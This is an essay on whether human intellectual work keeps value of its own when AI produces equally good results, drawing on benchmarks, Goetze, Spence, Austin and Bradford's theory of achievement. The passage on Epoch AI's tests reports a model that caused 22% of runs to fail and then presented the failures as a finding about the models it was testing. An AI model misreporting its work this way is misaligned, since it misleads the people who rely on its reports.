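# Why human intellectual work might be valued for its own sake when AI can produce comparable results

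## What remains of the case against generative AI when quality, pay and jobs are set aside

Generative AI is software, trained on very large collections of human work, that produces text, images, computer code, music or mathematical proofs on request. Most public objections to it are that its products are worse than a skilled person's, that companies built it from other people's work without asking or paying, or that it displaces jobs. A fourth objection, which gets less attention and is harder to state, is that human intellectual work is valuable in its own right. On this view, the world would lose something if machines took over that work, even if they did it equally well and nobody ended up poorer. Debates about this in the theory of value, the ethics of work and the philosophy of art are mostly older than the technology. They depend on the distinction between the artifact, which is the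 finished product (an essay, a proof, a judgment, a picture), and the process, which is the human activity that leads to it, including failed attempts and revisions.

Suppose a small press has bought the English rights to a Portuguese novel. Instead of commissioning a translator, who would need about eight months, the editor runs the book through an AI model and has an English text the next morning. Suppose also that the text is as good as the translator's would have been. Readers fluent in both languages would disagree about which they preferred and would find as many slips in one as in the other. Every writer whose work was used to train the model agreed to this beforehand and was content with the payment they received. The translator still gets her fee for this book and for all the books she would have translated after it. The title page names the model, so no reader mistakes the translation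 for hers.

In an equal-output case, the AI's work is as good as a human's, everyone whose work went into it has agreed and been paid, and nobody loses income. What, if anything, is still wrong with using AI?

One answer is "nothing". Readers wanted a good English version of the novel and they have one. The press would own less than usual, since United States copyright law protects only works with a human author, but a legislature could change that. People who answer this way probably hold an output-oriented account of translation, on which the process of translating matters only as a means to the texts it produces. Many other people feel that something is missing but struggle to say what. An objection that depends on one of the stipulations being false no longer holds once that stipulation becomes true, so the first step is to check how far the stipulations are from being true.

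### Quality

In mathematics the quality objection has mostly run out. The writer djbinder, in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, amid a wave of AI results. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's newest models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. With a proof like that, nobody can say that the machine's version is subtly less correct. (Whether a correct proof is all that mathematicians want is another matter, and one that some of them have taken up in public declarations.)

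Most paid intellectual work has no such checker. The best measure of how well AI does this work is probably *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which is based on real freelance commissions. It uses 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio work and web apps. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether its work is at least as good as what a paid professional produced for the same job. The share of projects that meet this standard, called the automation rate, was 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. Within about eight months it had reached 15.8%, with Claude Fable 5 in the lead, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital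 Labor Automation*. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for its cheaper Opus 5.5, in a table that Digital Matters' *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reprints.

The first stipulation of the equal-output case therefore already holds for roughly four in ten of these commissions, while the client would still do better with the person on the rest. The Center for AI Safety looked for a link between how long a job takes a person and whether AI can do it, and found none in its mid-2026 results. Current models could finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

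The measured automation rate also depends on how closely the judge examines the work. The Center built an AI judge to reduce its need for human evaluators, and the judge gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, while the humans gave it about 6%. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

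The research organisation Epoch AI held models to the stricter standard it applies to its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly. The two best met 65% of the employee criteria, and a manager would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at anything that required judgment. In a pilot experiment, one model set a limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the tested models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the newest, and again none reached the employee standard.

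The closest parallel to the translation case is in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked the model to reconstruct a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It produced a website with a piece on each of the course's 35 major works. Mollick thought the job would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the next was a children's game with bells to ring. The model also explained confidently why a poem's rhythm or wording mattered without looking at what Auden had said about the poem. Each repair took minutes, but the model detected none of the faults itself.

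A reader who objects to a machine translation of a novel because it is worse than a human one may be right about that novel this year. But according to a post on the blog noperator.dev, people who defend human work because its output is better have tied its value to a gap in capability, and that gap is narrowing. It could stop narrowing if taste proves much harder to train than coding. Still, a text in which competent judges, looking as closely as they like, could find nothing worse would answer the objection, and anyone who still objected to that text would have some other objection in mind.

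Some critics say that a text with no human intention behind it lacks something that comparing it with a human-written text would not reveal. They may be right. Their claim is about how the text was produced, so showing that the two texts are equally good would not refute it.

### Consent and payment

The objection about other people's work has a careful statement in Trystan Goetze's *AI Art is Theft* (2024), which starts from artists' protests against image generators and asks in what sense they are protesting against a theft. Goetze discards several senses. An art heist deprives the owner of the object, and scraping a digital image does not. Image generators do sometimes reproduce a particular picture, but rarely. A student who hands in an AI picture as her own work deceives her teacher, which is a different wrong (and the reason why the title page of the imagined novel names the model).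 What Goetze is left with is theft of labour, and the argument for it goes roughly like this:

1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour. This is John Locke's starting point.
2. Someone who works on materials that they have a right to use mixes their labour with the materials and comes to own the result.
3. The same goes for work of the mind. Its materials are language, ideas, stories, techniques and works in the public domain, which belong to nobody in particular, so artists own the pictures they make with them.
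4. Developers collected artists' pictures from the web in enormous numbers and built image generators with them. One common dataset holds nearly five billion images with captions.
5. The artists did not agree to this use, and no established custom of sharing covers it.
6. To use what belongs to someone else without their consent is theft, even if the owner still has the original.

The conclusion is that the generators depend on stolen labour, much as a cake does if the baker stole the grain, however hard the baker worked.

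The argument depends mostly on premise 5. Artists constantly learn from one another's pictures without asking, so unless nearly all art is theft, it is unclear why training a model is. Goetze answers that artists put their work online on the understanding that other people will look at it, learn from it and make things of their own. Training a commercial model on it falls outside that understanding, just as selling advertisements falls outside the reasons people share family news on a social network. But customs that predate a technology may not cover it, and it is not obvious that they prohibit what they don't cover. Goetze relies here on other philosophers' view that taking information from people is impermissible by default, as when someone secretly copies a classmate's notes, so readers who do not share that view will not accept the premise.

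Goetze's argument has no premise about whether making pictures is a good way to spend one's time. Goetze rejects a reading of Locke on which labourers deserve property because labour is unpleasant, which would give artists who enjoy their work a weaker claim. What people own through their labour, "be it painful or otherwise", follows from their owning themselves. An illustrator who hated every hour at the desk therefore has the same complaint against the scrapers as one who loved it. The complaint no longer applies if the illustrator consents. Goetze allows this for generative adversarial networks, an older type of image generator that developers can train on a smaller collection. If everything in the collection is in the public domain or used with its makers' permission, the ethical fault is gone. Silk (2025), in *The Merits (and Misgivings) of Gen-AI Art*, similarly asks critics of AI art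 what they would say about an artist who trained a model only on the artist's own pictures.

Payment without consent does less to answer the objection. Goetze thinks royalties would still leave an injustice, because a machine that works at such speed and scale would go on "suffocating the competition" while the gains went to companies that were already rich. That is a fair point about who earns what, so it belongs with the objection about jobs. Consent, for its part, cannot protect an illustrator from competition. As Silk observes, a single image has almost no effect on a model trained on whole libraries. If she refuses, developers can use the work of those who agreed, and the model will compete with her just the same. Her work has not been stolen, so any complaint she still has is about something other than theft.

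American courts have been considering a related legal question, whether AI companies may train their systems on copyrighted work without permission, and have so far reached different answers. The Rio Times summarises the cases in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026). In June 2025 two California judges found that AI companies' training was fair use, the exception in copyright law that permits some copying without a licence, although one said that such copying will often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used summaries of court cases from the legal publisher Westlaw to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI is fair use. Anthropic settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and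 the settlement received final approval in July 2026. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance, an organisation for writers.

The settlement paid for pirated copies after the fact, so it is not the consent that Goetze asks for. It is still the right sort of remedy for this complaint, though a licence agreed in advance would be better. None of these disputes depends on whether writing books is worthwhile for the person who writes them.

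### Jobs

Goetze cites a claim by Jeffrey Katzenberg, a co-founder of DreamWorks Animation, that AI might soon replace up to 90% of animation jobs. If that happened, the animators would lose both their wages and the daily work of animating. People who object to displacement seldom say which loss they mean, because the two usually go together.

Paying displaced people what they would have earned, for as long as they would have earned it, would in principle fully answer the income objection too. An insurance payout or a public income of the same size buys the same things as a wage. Whether any government or company would do this is very doubtful, and for working artists that doubt is the urgent problem. But it is a doubt about politics, and it would apply equally to people whose old jobs had nothing valuable about them.

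The loss of the activity itself is a separate objection. Goetze quotes the philosopher John Danaher, who worried in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that automation had begun to reach the pursuits people most associate with a flourishing life, including moral reasoning, scientific discovery and artistic creation. Goetze adds that earlier machines mostly took over dull or dangerous jobs, whereas image generators threaten to replace the human practice of visual art itself. Goetze then turns to the theft, on the ground that artists are suffering from it now, and does not develop the worry about the practice any further.

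Losing the job may not mean losing the activity. The translator in the equal-output case has her full income and eight free months in which she can translate whatever she likes. Silk thinks that in the arts, too, fewer people may live by their work and more may make things for themselves, and asks why the world of art should be worse off for it. Much paid intellectual work is also work that nobody would do unpaid, and its disappearance might be a relief.

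However, some people keep working when they could stop. In the Harvard Gazette's *What is creativity without sweat and tears?*, a set of interviews about AI and struggle, the psychiatrist Robert Waldinger says he could have retired by now but keeps working because the work satisfies him. He also says that people in his long-running study of adult lives remained proud of good work that had meant something to them and to others. The translator's private translations may mean a great deal to her, but it is harder for them to matter to others when the press already has its book.

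### Two distinctions about value

Anyone who claims that money cannot replace an activity has to explain how the activity is valuable. Philosophers usually start by distinguishing instrumental value, which a thing has because of what it brings about, from final value, which it has for its own sake. The translator's fee has instrumental value, while most people would say her enjoyment of a good sentence has final value.

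Christine Korsgaard, in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), pointed out that philosophers had confused the question of whether something is good as a means or as an end with the question of where its goodness comes from. The words "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" properly answer the second question. A thing has intrinsic value if its goodness comes from the thing itself, and extrinsic value if its goodness comes from elsewhere, for instance from its relation to some person or event. People who use "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental" miss a possibility that Korsgaard wanted to keep open, that something can be good as an end and still owe its goodness to something outside it.

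Shelly Kagan's *Rethinking Intrinsic Value* (1998) gives the example of the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation in 1863. A perfect duplicate would write just as well, but people value Lincoln's pen for its own sake because of its role in that event, so its value is both final and extrinsic. A sceptic can reply that the pen is only a means to feeling close to history, which would make its value instrumental. But the feeling seems to depend on a prior belief that this pen matters, since it vanishes when someone learns that the pen in the display case is the duplicate.

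The translation case shows why the distinction between intrinsic and final value matters. If the machine's English text and the translator's agreed word for word, they would be the same considered in themselves. The human version could then have no final value that the other lacked if final value always had to be intrinsic. If final value can depend on history, the two could differ in final value, but they need not. Every book has a history, including its delivery and storage, and most of that history adds no final value. Anyone who thinks a translator's eight months of thought does add some needs to give a reason.

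The same questions apply to the activity as to the artifact. In the Harvard Gazette interviews, the philosopher Jeff Behrends says that nearly all the main theories of a good life make room for struggle and achievement but disagree about why. On one theory, struggle is good because reaching the end is pleasant. Its value is then instrumental, and a machine that supplied the pleasure directly would do as well, a prospect that worries Behrends. On another, getting what one wants is good, so the value of the struggle depends largely on whether the translator wants the novel to exist in English or wants to have translated it. Only the third theory, on which sacrificing and then succeeding is good for people whatever it feels like, directly makes the activity valuable for its own sake.

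### What people mean by valuing intellectual labour

The phrase covers at least four things, and arguments about AI tend to slide from one to another.

Someone may value the effort, the hours and the concentration as such, but this is the hardest version to defend on its own. Zoë Johnson King, another philosopher interviewed by the Harvard Gazette, loves trying hard and thinks that what people invest in a goal often adds to the credit they deserve. But she doesn't think effort is an end in itself regardless of the goal, and she considers trying hard in a stupid direction a waste. Nobody would think better of a translated book because the translator lost her dictionary and needed an extra month.

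Someone may value the understanding that comes from doing the work. Waldinger had to write an essay every week at school, agonised over it, and now thinks he was learning to reason as much as to write. A translator comes to know two languages, and one novel, in a way that ordinary readers do not. A defender of AI can ask whether people could gain the same understanding in another way, and perhaps they could gain some of it by, say, closely comparing the machine's version with the original.

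Valuing the achievement means valuing difficult work done well, with the process and the result valued together. Achievement takes more than effort, because a translator can work for eight months and produce a bad book. It also differs from understanding, because someone can understand a novel perfectly and still be unable to translate it well into English. Johnson King says she cares about more than whether her papers are right: "It matters to me that I wrote it."

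The translator's role depends on her standing among other people. The press turns to her, she answers to the novelist for her choices, and readers write to her when they disagree. If she translated only for herself, she could keep the effort, the understanding and quite possibly the achievement, but she would lose the role. The role can also remain after the other three are lost. Mathias Risse, a philosopher who now regards the AI model Claude as something like a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that a person still has to judge what it produces. A press might keep its translator on for that purpose, with her name on the title page and very little translating to do.

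In an equal-output case, the artifact is as good, the people behind the training data have consented and been paid, and nobody loses income. Two questions remain. The first is whether the human process has any value, final or instrumental, that the artifact alone would not provide, and if so, whether that value lies in the effort, the understanding, the achievement or the role. The second is whether, if something of value is lost when a machine takes over, the loss is only a reason for regret, or whether it also gives a particular person a complaint that others must answer, or even justifies restricting the use of AI.

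## How the making of a thing can matter to its value

Whether the human process of making something has value beyond the thing made depends on what the process does. In *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, Shira Gur-Arieh and Sina Fazelpour (2026) distinguish three functions such a process can have, and writing a letter of apology can have all three. It gives the recipient some evidence that the sender cares, because people who don't care seldom take the trouble (the evidentiary function). It may also change the sender, who has to think about what they did and whom it hurt (the formative function). And the fact that the sender wrote the letter may be part of what makes it an apology rather than a page of apologetic sentences (the constitutive function).

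Generative AI lets people get a letter without writing it, which Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour call decoupling. On an output-oriented account, nothing is lost as long as the letter reads as well as one the sender wrote. Each of the functions gives a reason to disagree, but some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

### Evidence about the maker

The theory of how making a thing can serve as evidence comes from economics. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how employers can learn from an applicant's education when they cannot see in advance how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's account, education is informative only if it is harder for less productive people to acquire, whether in time, money or mental strain.

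In Spence's numerical example, each worker in one group is worth 1 to the employer and each worker in another is worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. An amount of education y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to everyone whose education reaches some level y\* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers won't get that much education if 1 > 2 − y\*, that is, if y\* > 1. More productive workers will if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, that is, if y\* < 2. So at any level between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, and the employer pays all workers what they are worth.

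If a tool cut the less productive workers' cost to y/2 as well, they would forgo the education only if y\* were above 2, while the others would get it only if y\* were below 2. No level of y\* would then separate the groups, so the employer could learn nothing about a worker's productivity from the education, even if it were as good as ever.

In an invented example, a professor receives applications from 200 students who want to join her research group, half of them keen and half indifferent. Before AI, 80 of the keen students and 20 of the indifferent ones write a letter tailored to her research, so a tailored letter raises the chance that its writer is keen from 50% to 80%. With AI, 95 of the keen students and 90 of the indifferent ones send such a letter. The chance is now 95 in 185, about 51%, so the letter is almost no help in judging who is keen. A student who still spends a weekend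 writing her own letter gets the same 51%, because the professor can't tell it from the others. Economists have begun to look for this loss of information in real cover letters.

Spence's example also shows that a process's usefulness as evidence proves little about its value. In the example, education adds nothing to anyone's productivity. If the two groups are the same size, an employer with no information pays everyone the average, 1.5. If y\* is 1.2, the more productive workers get 2 but spend 0.6 on education, which leaves them 1.4, while the others get 1. Everybody would be better off if nobody signalled. Real education usually does more than this, as Spence allows, and getting people into the right jobs is worth something. But where a process serves only as evidence, the time and money it takes are a drawback, and a quicker or cheaper test of the same trait would be an improvement.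 If the professor could find out in a ten-minute conversation which students were keen, she would have no reason to miss the letters.

### Changes in the maker

On the formative view, the difficulty of a task is what makes it useful. A teacher may set an essay because working out and revising an argument develops the student's ability to argue. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also give the examples of keeping a journal and requiring peer reviewers to explain their verdicts. The same requirement can look wasteful or indispensable depending on which function one has in mind. Scholars have cited both functions in defending "hard look" review, in which American courts expect agencies to justify their regulations in detail.

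The psychologist Michael Richardson, with Varlet and other colleagues, makes the general case for formation in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people learn to paint or prove theorems by trying, failing and revising, not by examining finished paintings or reading completed proofs. This is a little overstated, since painters do study paintings and mathematicians read many proofs, but hardly anyone gets good at either skill by study alone.

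A lot of effort doesn't change the person making it, though. *Procedural Collapse* (2026), an analysis of writing with language models, divides the work of writing into an instrumental part, which a tool can take over without affecting what the writer understands, and a part that reshapes the writer's understanding. The paper calls the second part "constitutive", but in Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour's terms it is formative. A translator loses nothing by letting software number the chapters, but if she lets it decide what an ambiguous sentence means, she skips the part she would have learned from.

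If intellectual work matters because it develops understanding in the person doing it, then the work is a means to that understanding. The understanding may well be valuable for its own sake, but the work matters only as long as nothing else develops that understanding equally well. Whether the work matters for this reason is therefore partly a question for experiments.

### What makes the thing what it is

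In 2022 Bob Dylan's publisher, Simon & Schuster, sold copies of his book *The Philosophy of Modern Song* for $599 each, with a letter saying that Dylan had signed them by hand. Fans compared photographs online and noticed that many of the signatures were nearly identical. An autopen, a machine that moves a pen through a stored copy of someone's signature, had made them. The publisher offered refunds and Dylan apologised. Pegah Moradi and Karen Levy's *A Fountain Pen Come to Life* (2024) points out that in a sense the books did contain Dylan's own signature, which he had written once and the machine had repeated. But the fans had wanted copies that Dylan had signed himself.

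The buyers' most obvious complaint was that the publisher had told them something false. But deception can't fully explain their objection, because collectors also pay less for autographs they know are autopenned. The publisher had a reason to write the false letter only because people already cared whether Dylan had signed by hand.

After a mass shooting at Michigan State University in February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College sent its students a message of condolence. A note at the end disclosed that the message was a paraphrase of text from ChatGPT. Many students took offence, even though nobody had deceived them. According to Moradi and Levy, they said that the message lacked empathy and fitted a pattern of apathy at the university.

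It isn't obvious which function had failed here. One way to find out is to ask whether the recipients would have been satisfied with the same information from another source. If knowing for certain that the staff were grieving would have satisfied the students, they had wanted the email as evidence. If they would still have felt that the college owed them words of its own, the writing was part of what they wanted. The test gives a clear result for the autograph. The fans weren't trying to infer anything about Dylan's character or abilities, and no information about him would have replaced a book he had signed. People probably want condolences for both reasons. In 2004 the Army Times reported that an autopen had signed the letters that Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, sent to the families of soldiers killed in Iraq. Rumsfeld said he had wanted to reach the families quickly.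 A retired colonel asked how officials could feel the impact of a death if they never looked at the letter. That complaint is formative, since it assumes that signing should affect the person who signs.

The philosopher J. L. Austin provided a theory for cases like these in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), arguing that some utterances are actions. Someone who says "I promise" in the right circumstances has thereby promised, but the effect depends on who says the words and in what setting. An actor who says them on stage has promised nothing. Likewise, a program that produces "I am sorry" on its own account has probably not apologised to anyone.

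The harder case is a person who asks a chatbot for a draft, agrees with every word and sends it. People have long signed sympathy cards with verses written by strangers, and few of the bereaved feel cheated. So an apology or a condolence may require only that the sender stand behind the words. Austin's account shows that the words alone are not enough, but it leaves open how much more the sender has to do.

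Other constitutive relations come from rules. A statute, a will or a guilty plea has legal effect only if people produce it by the prescribed procedure, whatever its wording. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour also count Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement as a constitutive account, because Bradford treats a difficult process and its product as parts of one thing. Richardson and colleagues go furthest, treating a proof or a piece of craft as only a "preserved trace" of the activity behind it, which is the real work. If so, a machine that supplies only the finished proof has supplied rather little. But their thesis is mainly about what intelligence is, so someone could accept it and still think that a reader who needs the theorem needs only the finished proof.

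Only some of these constitutive claims are also claims of final value. Signing a will in front of witnesses is part of making it a will, but the law requires this to prevent fraud and hasty decisions, and nobody values the signing for its own sake. Dylan's signature is more like Lincoln's pen, which people value for its own sake because of its part in a particular event. Calling a process constitutive tells us something about what the artifact is, but not whether or why being that kind of thing is good.

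Constitutive claims also complicate the equal-output case, which stipulates that the AI's artifact is as good as the human one. That is easy to imagine for a floor plan. But a text can't be as good an apology as a sincere one if nobody has apologised, even if it is better worded. For practices like apology, the stipulation can only mean that the words are equally good.

### Who loses, and when anyone notices

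Teachers, employers and editors notice the loss of evidence almost at once, because the texts they receive no longer help them make decisions. The loss also affects people who never use AI. A student who spends a weekend on her letter gets no more credit for it than students who used AI, because the professor knows that AI could have written it.

When AI does intellectual work, the people who lose most are those who would have learned by doing it, especially beginners. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour add that others are harmed too, since a young scholar who never develops judgment will later be a poor reviewer and mentor. This harm can take years to show and is hard to trace to a cause, which also makes it easy to assert without much evidence.

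Someone who receives an artifact may not know that its constitutive value is missing. If nobody had compared photographs, Dylan's fans would have gone on enjoying their books. The maker can also lose something. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour imagine a language model that perfectly predicts what a citizen would have said in a public consultation. The agency receives the same comment it would have received from the citizen, but the citizen has had no part in the decision, and telling them how accurate the simulation was would not make up for that.

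### One text, several purposes

Before machines could write essays, one teacher could assign an essay to test students and another could give the same assignment for practice, without ever discussing the difference. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour describe such a text as a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something that different groups can share without agreeing on what it is for. Once people can get the artifact without the process, the purposes separate, and people may have to say which one they meant. This separation is second-order decoupling, and it happened in a few places well before language models.

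The United States Constitution says that a president who approves a bill "shall sign it". In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president may direct a subordinate to affix the signature, for example by autopen, but may not delegate the decision to approve the bill. The office relied on a principle of English law, which it traced to cases from the early seventeenth century, that a person can sign a document by someone else's hand. In 2011 Barack Obama used an autopen to sign an extension of the Patriot Act while he was abroad. The office regards the signature as authenticating a decision the president has already made, while a rival view holds that signing in person is itself a step in making a law, a disagreement that made no practical difference when presidents signed every bill by hand.

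Donald Trump's attacks on pardons issued under Joe Biden have drawn on both evidentiary and constitutive arguments. In June 2025 Trump ordered an investigation, citing doubts about whether Biden had known of the actions taken in his name. That worry is evidentiary, because it treats an autopen signature as poor proof that the president made the decision. By March 2026 prosecutors had dropped the criminal inquiry, according to CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*, though Fox News' *Former DOJ official warns ‘very disturbing things’ happened around Biden’s autopen pardons* reported that they were still pursuing it. In December 2025 Trump went further and declared that any pardon signed by autopen was void. That claim is constitutive, because it treats signing by hand as part of what makes a pardon valid. PolitiFact rated it false because the legal experts it consulted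 said that the Constitution does not require presidents to sign pardons directly.

Public comments on regulations can also be valued either for their arguments or as evidence that citizens cared enough to write. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, received 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General later found that 18 million of them were fake, as Axios reported in *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). About 8.5 million came from the broadband industry and 7.7 million from one 19-year-old college student, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. For an agency interested only in the arguments, the fakes were mostly a nuisance, because repeating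 an argument doesn't make it stronger, but they destroyed most of the comments' value as evidence of public concern.

The fraud makes this an imperfect test, since fake comments are objectionable on any view. A clearer test is the case where real residents agree to let software write for them, a question that now arises in practice. A news story carried by Government Technology describes more than 20,000 comments that the AI-powered advocacy platform CiviClick generated against a Southern California proposal to phase out gas appliances. The regulator then scrapped the proposal.

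### What institutions are likely to repair

Institutions can change their practices to recover a function lost to decoupling, but recovering one function need not restore the others. An oral exam shows a teacher what a student understands but gives the student no practice in building a written argument. A chatbot that asks students Socratic questions may help them learn, but it gives the teacher no evidence of what they can do alone.

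Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour predict that institutions will mostly repair the evidentiary function and neglect the other two. The people who design exams and hiring procedures need the evidence themselves, so they notice its loss immediately, and the loss is fairly easy to describe to a committee. The examples so far fit this prediction. Employers are giving less weight to cover letters and more to interviews and work trials, some teachers have moved to oral exams, and at least one newsroom now accepts pitches only by phone. But a few examples can't show that institutions are neglecting the other functions, and some repairs serve more than one. Students who write an essay in a supervised room, for example, both produce evidence and get the practice.

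Another prediction is that institutions will come to describe a practice as if its output had been the point all along. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour illustrate this with the notes that doctors write about patients. Hospitals are adopting AI scribes on the promise of faster records, which is purely a benefit if a note is just a record. For trainees, however, writing the note can be when they have to turn scattered observations into a diagnosis. An academic journal might also come to treat the output as the point. If its editors can't tell how much of a paper AI wrote, they may decide to judge papers only by their contribution, even though nobody there has concluded that the process is worthless.

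In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), the philosopher Albert Borgmann contrasts the hearth with central heating. A hearth gave a household warmth, but also wood to chop, a fire to tend and a place to gather. Central heating supplies only the warmth. Once a household has it, chopping and tending look like an inefficient way to get warm, though they didn't look that way when they were part of the household's day. C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture, from a 2024 paper of that name, explains how people inside a practice can come to see it just as narrowly. Their values start out rich and hard to put into words. An institution offers a simplified version, typically a number such as a citation count, which gradually takes over their thinking about what matters, so that a researcher who began by wanting to understand something ends up wanting to be cited.

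Both accounts share a weakness. Most people with central heating could chop wood but do not, and it is hard to tell from the outside whether they have forgotten something valuable or correctly noticed that it was a chore. If every preference for the output counts as a sign of capture, no evidence could show that a practice was only a means. Nguyen's account is more persuasive when people can remember wanting something else and would, on reflection, prefer to want it again.

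### What a claim of loss has to show

Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour measure losses against what they call the traditional process, meaning the way people made an artifact before generative AI. That process already included search engines and other software, and its date has no special significance. Earlier tools also removed effort, mostly without protest. A device patented in 1803 moved a second pen in step with the writer's own, so that one person could write two copies of a letter at once, and signature stamps and electronic signatures are now routine. When the chef Gordon Ramsay argued that he wasn't bound by the lease on a London pub because his father-in-law had signed it with Ramsay's autopen, the judge found that Ramsay had authorised his father-in-law to make such contracts and held Ramsay to the lease. A handwritten signature doesn't make a lease work any better, because the signature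 only has to show approval.

The amount of effort a tool saves is a poor guide to whether anything is lost by using it. Bernard Suits, a philosopher of games, pointed out that someone who climbs a mountain with ropes has still climbed it, while someone who arrives by helicopter has not. That is a good test for mountaineers, but an engineer who has to repair a weather station on the summit should take the helicopter. Which kinds of help spoil an activity depends on what the activity is for, so we can't judge this from the tool alone.

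Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour accept that whoever claims a loss must explain why the displaced activity remains essential even when an automated alternative exists. They also allow that people may revise what they want from a practice. A college could decide, for instance, that it now wants to develop skill in working with AI. Conventions about condolence could also change, as they presumably did when printed cards arrived.

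The translator in the equal-output case has trouble meeting this burden on evidentiary grounds, because the press has a text that competent judges cannot fault and needs no evidence of anyone's skill. Formative grounds are better, since eight months with the novel would have made her a better translator and a better reader of Portuguese. How much that matters to anyone else depends partly on whether later books will need translators, and the equal-output case suggests that they might not. The constitutive claim would be that a translation is one person's considered reading of another person's book, so the machine's text, however good, is something else. Some readers want a person's reading and can see from the title page that they haven't got one, but those who only want the novel in English won't miss it. To convince them that something of value is gone, a defender of the translator has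 to explain why a person's difficult work, done well, is worth anything beyond the text it produces.

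## Achievement: difficult work done well

The most developed answer is in Gwen Bradford's book *Achievement* (2015). Bradford noticed that people give up a great deal for their achievements, but philosophers had written very little about what an achievement is. She defines it as a difficult process that competently causes a product. Bradford (2016) gives examples in *Featured Philosop-her*, a short statement of the theory. An acorn that grows into an oak achieves nothing. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for a man with one arm, but not for most people. Winning at chess can be an achievement, but winning the lottery can't. Strictly, the achievement is the process and the product together, so a translator's achievement would include her eight months at the desk as well as the English novel.

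An achievement can be valuable even if its product isn't. Standing on top of Everest has little value in itself, but Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay's climb was a great achievement. Bradford therefore rejects what she calls the simple product view, on which an achievement is worth only as much as its product. A defender of this view can reply that the climb is itself the valuable product. Bradford expects any plausible explanation of why the climb is valuable, such as the courage or stamina it took, to come back to its difficulty.

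Bradford's main example has two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good books. Smith has the usual trouble with procrastination and writer's block. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog while he is writing, suffers from depression and finds the work agonising. She thinks Jones's achievement is clearly more valuable. Since the books are equally good, the extra value has to come from the process, and the only relevant difference there is that Jones had a harder time.

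Most people probably share the reaction, but it is less clear what prompts it. They may admire Jones's fortitude in grief, which he could have shown just as well by keeping a shop open. Hardly anyone would want Smith to go through a year like Jones's in order to achieve more.

### Difficulty and competence

Bradford defines difficulty in terms of effort. Talking in one's native language is complex, but it isn't difficult because it takes no effort. Holding a heavy rock overhead is difficult even though it is simple. The same task can take one person more effort than another, so difficulty is always relative to a person or group.

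According to Hasko von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity towards difficulty. Otherwise, a light task that went on for long enough would count as more difficult than an hour of the hardest concentration. On an invented scale from 0 to 10 with the cut-off at 5, an hour at 8 adds to a task's difficulty, but a month of filing at 2 does not. How much difficulty an achievement needs then depends on the kind of activity, with board games needing less than marathons. Von Kriegstein finds this strange, because every activity belongs to many kinds. The same translation of a short story might be difficult enough if classed as desk work but not if classed as literary translation.

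The competence condition excludes luck. Bradford's idea is that people who achieve something know what they are doing, and she measures this by their justified true beliefs about how their actions lead to the product. Beliefs that cover more of the causal chain weigh more. The degree of competence is then a fraction:

competence = (weight of the justified true beliefs the person has) ÷ (weight of all those the person could have)

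In her example, Rudy drives well but thinks his car runs on AA batteries. He competently gets from one place to another but does not competently move the pistons.

Bradford adds that Rudy would be a more competent driver if he understood the engine. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *Succeeding Competently*, disagrees, since a driving test rightly awards no points for understanding the engine. He also imagines Ben, who has learned every fact about cars and roads but has never sat in a car and would be a danger to other drivers. Von Kriegstein instead defines competent success by what people do. Roughly, someone succeeds competently if her actions make success likely, she chooses them for that reason or at least knows they have this effect, and she succeeds through them. A man who builds a promising business in order to be a millionaire by 24, but gets his million because an uncle dies, does not meet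 the last condition.

### Why this would be good for its own sake

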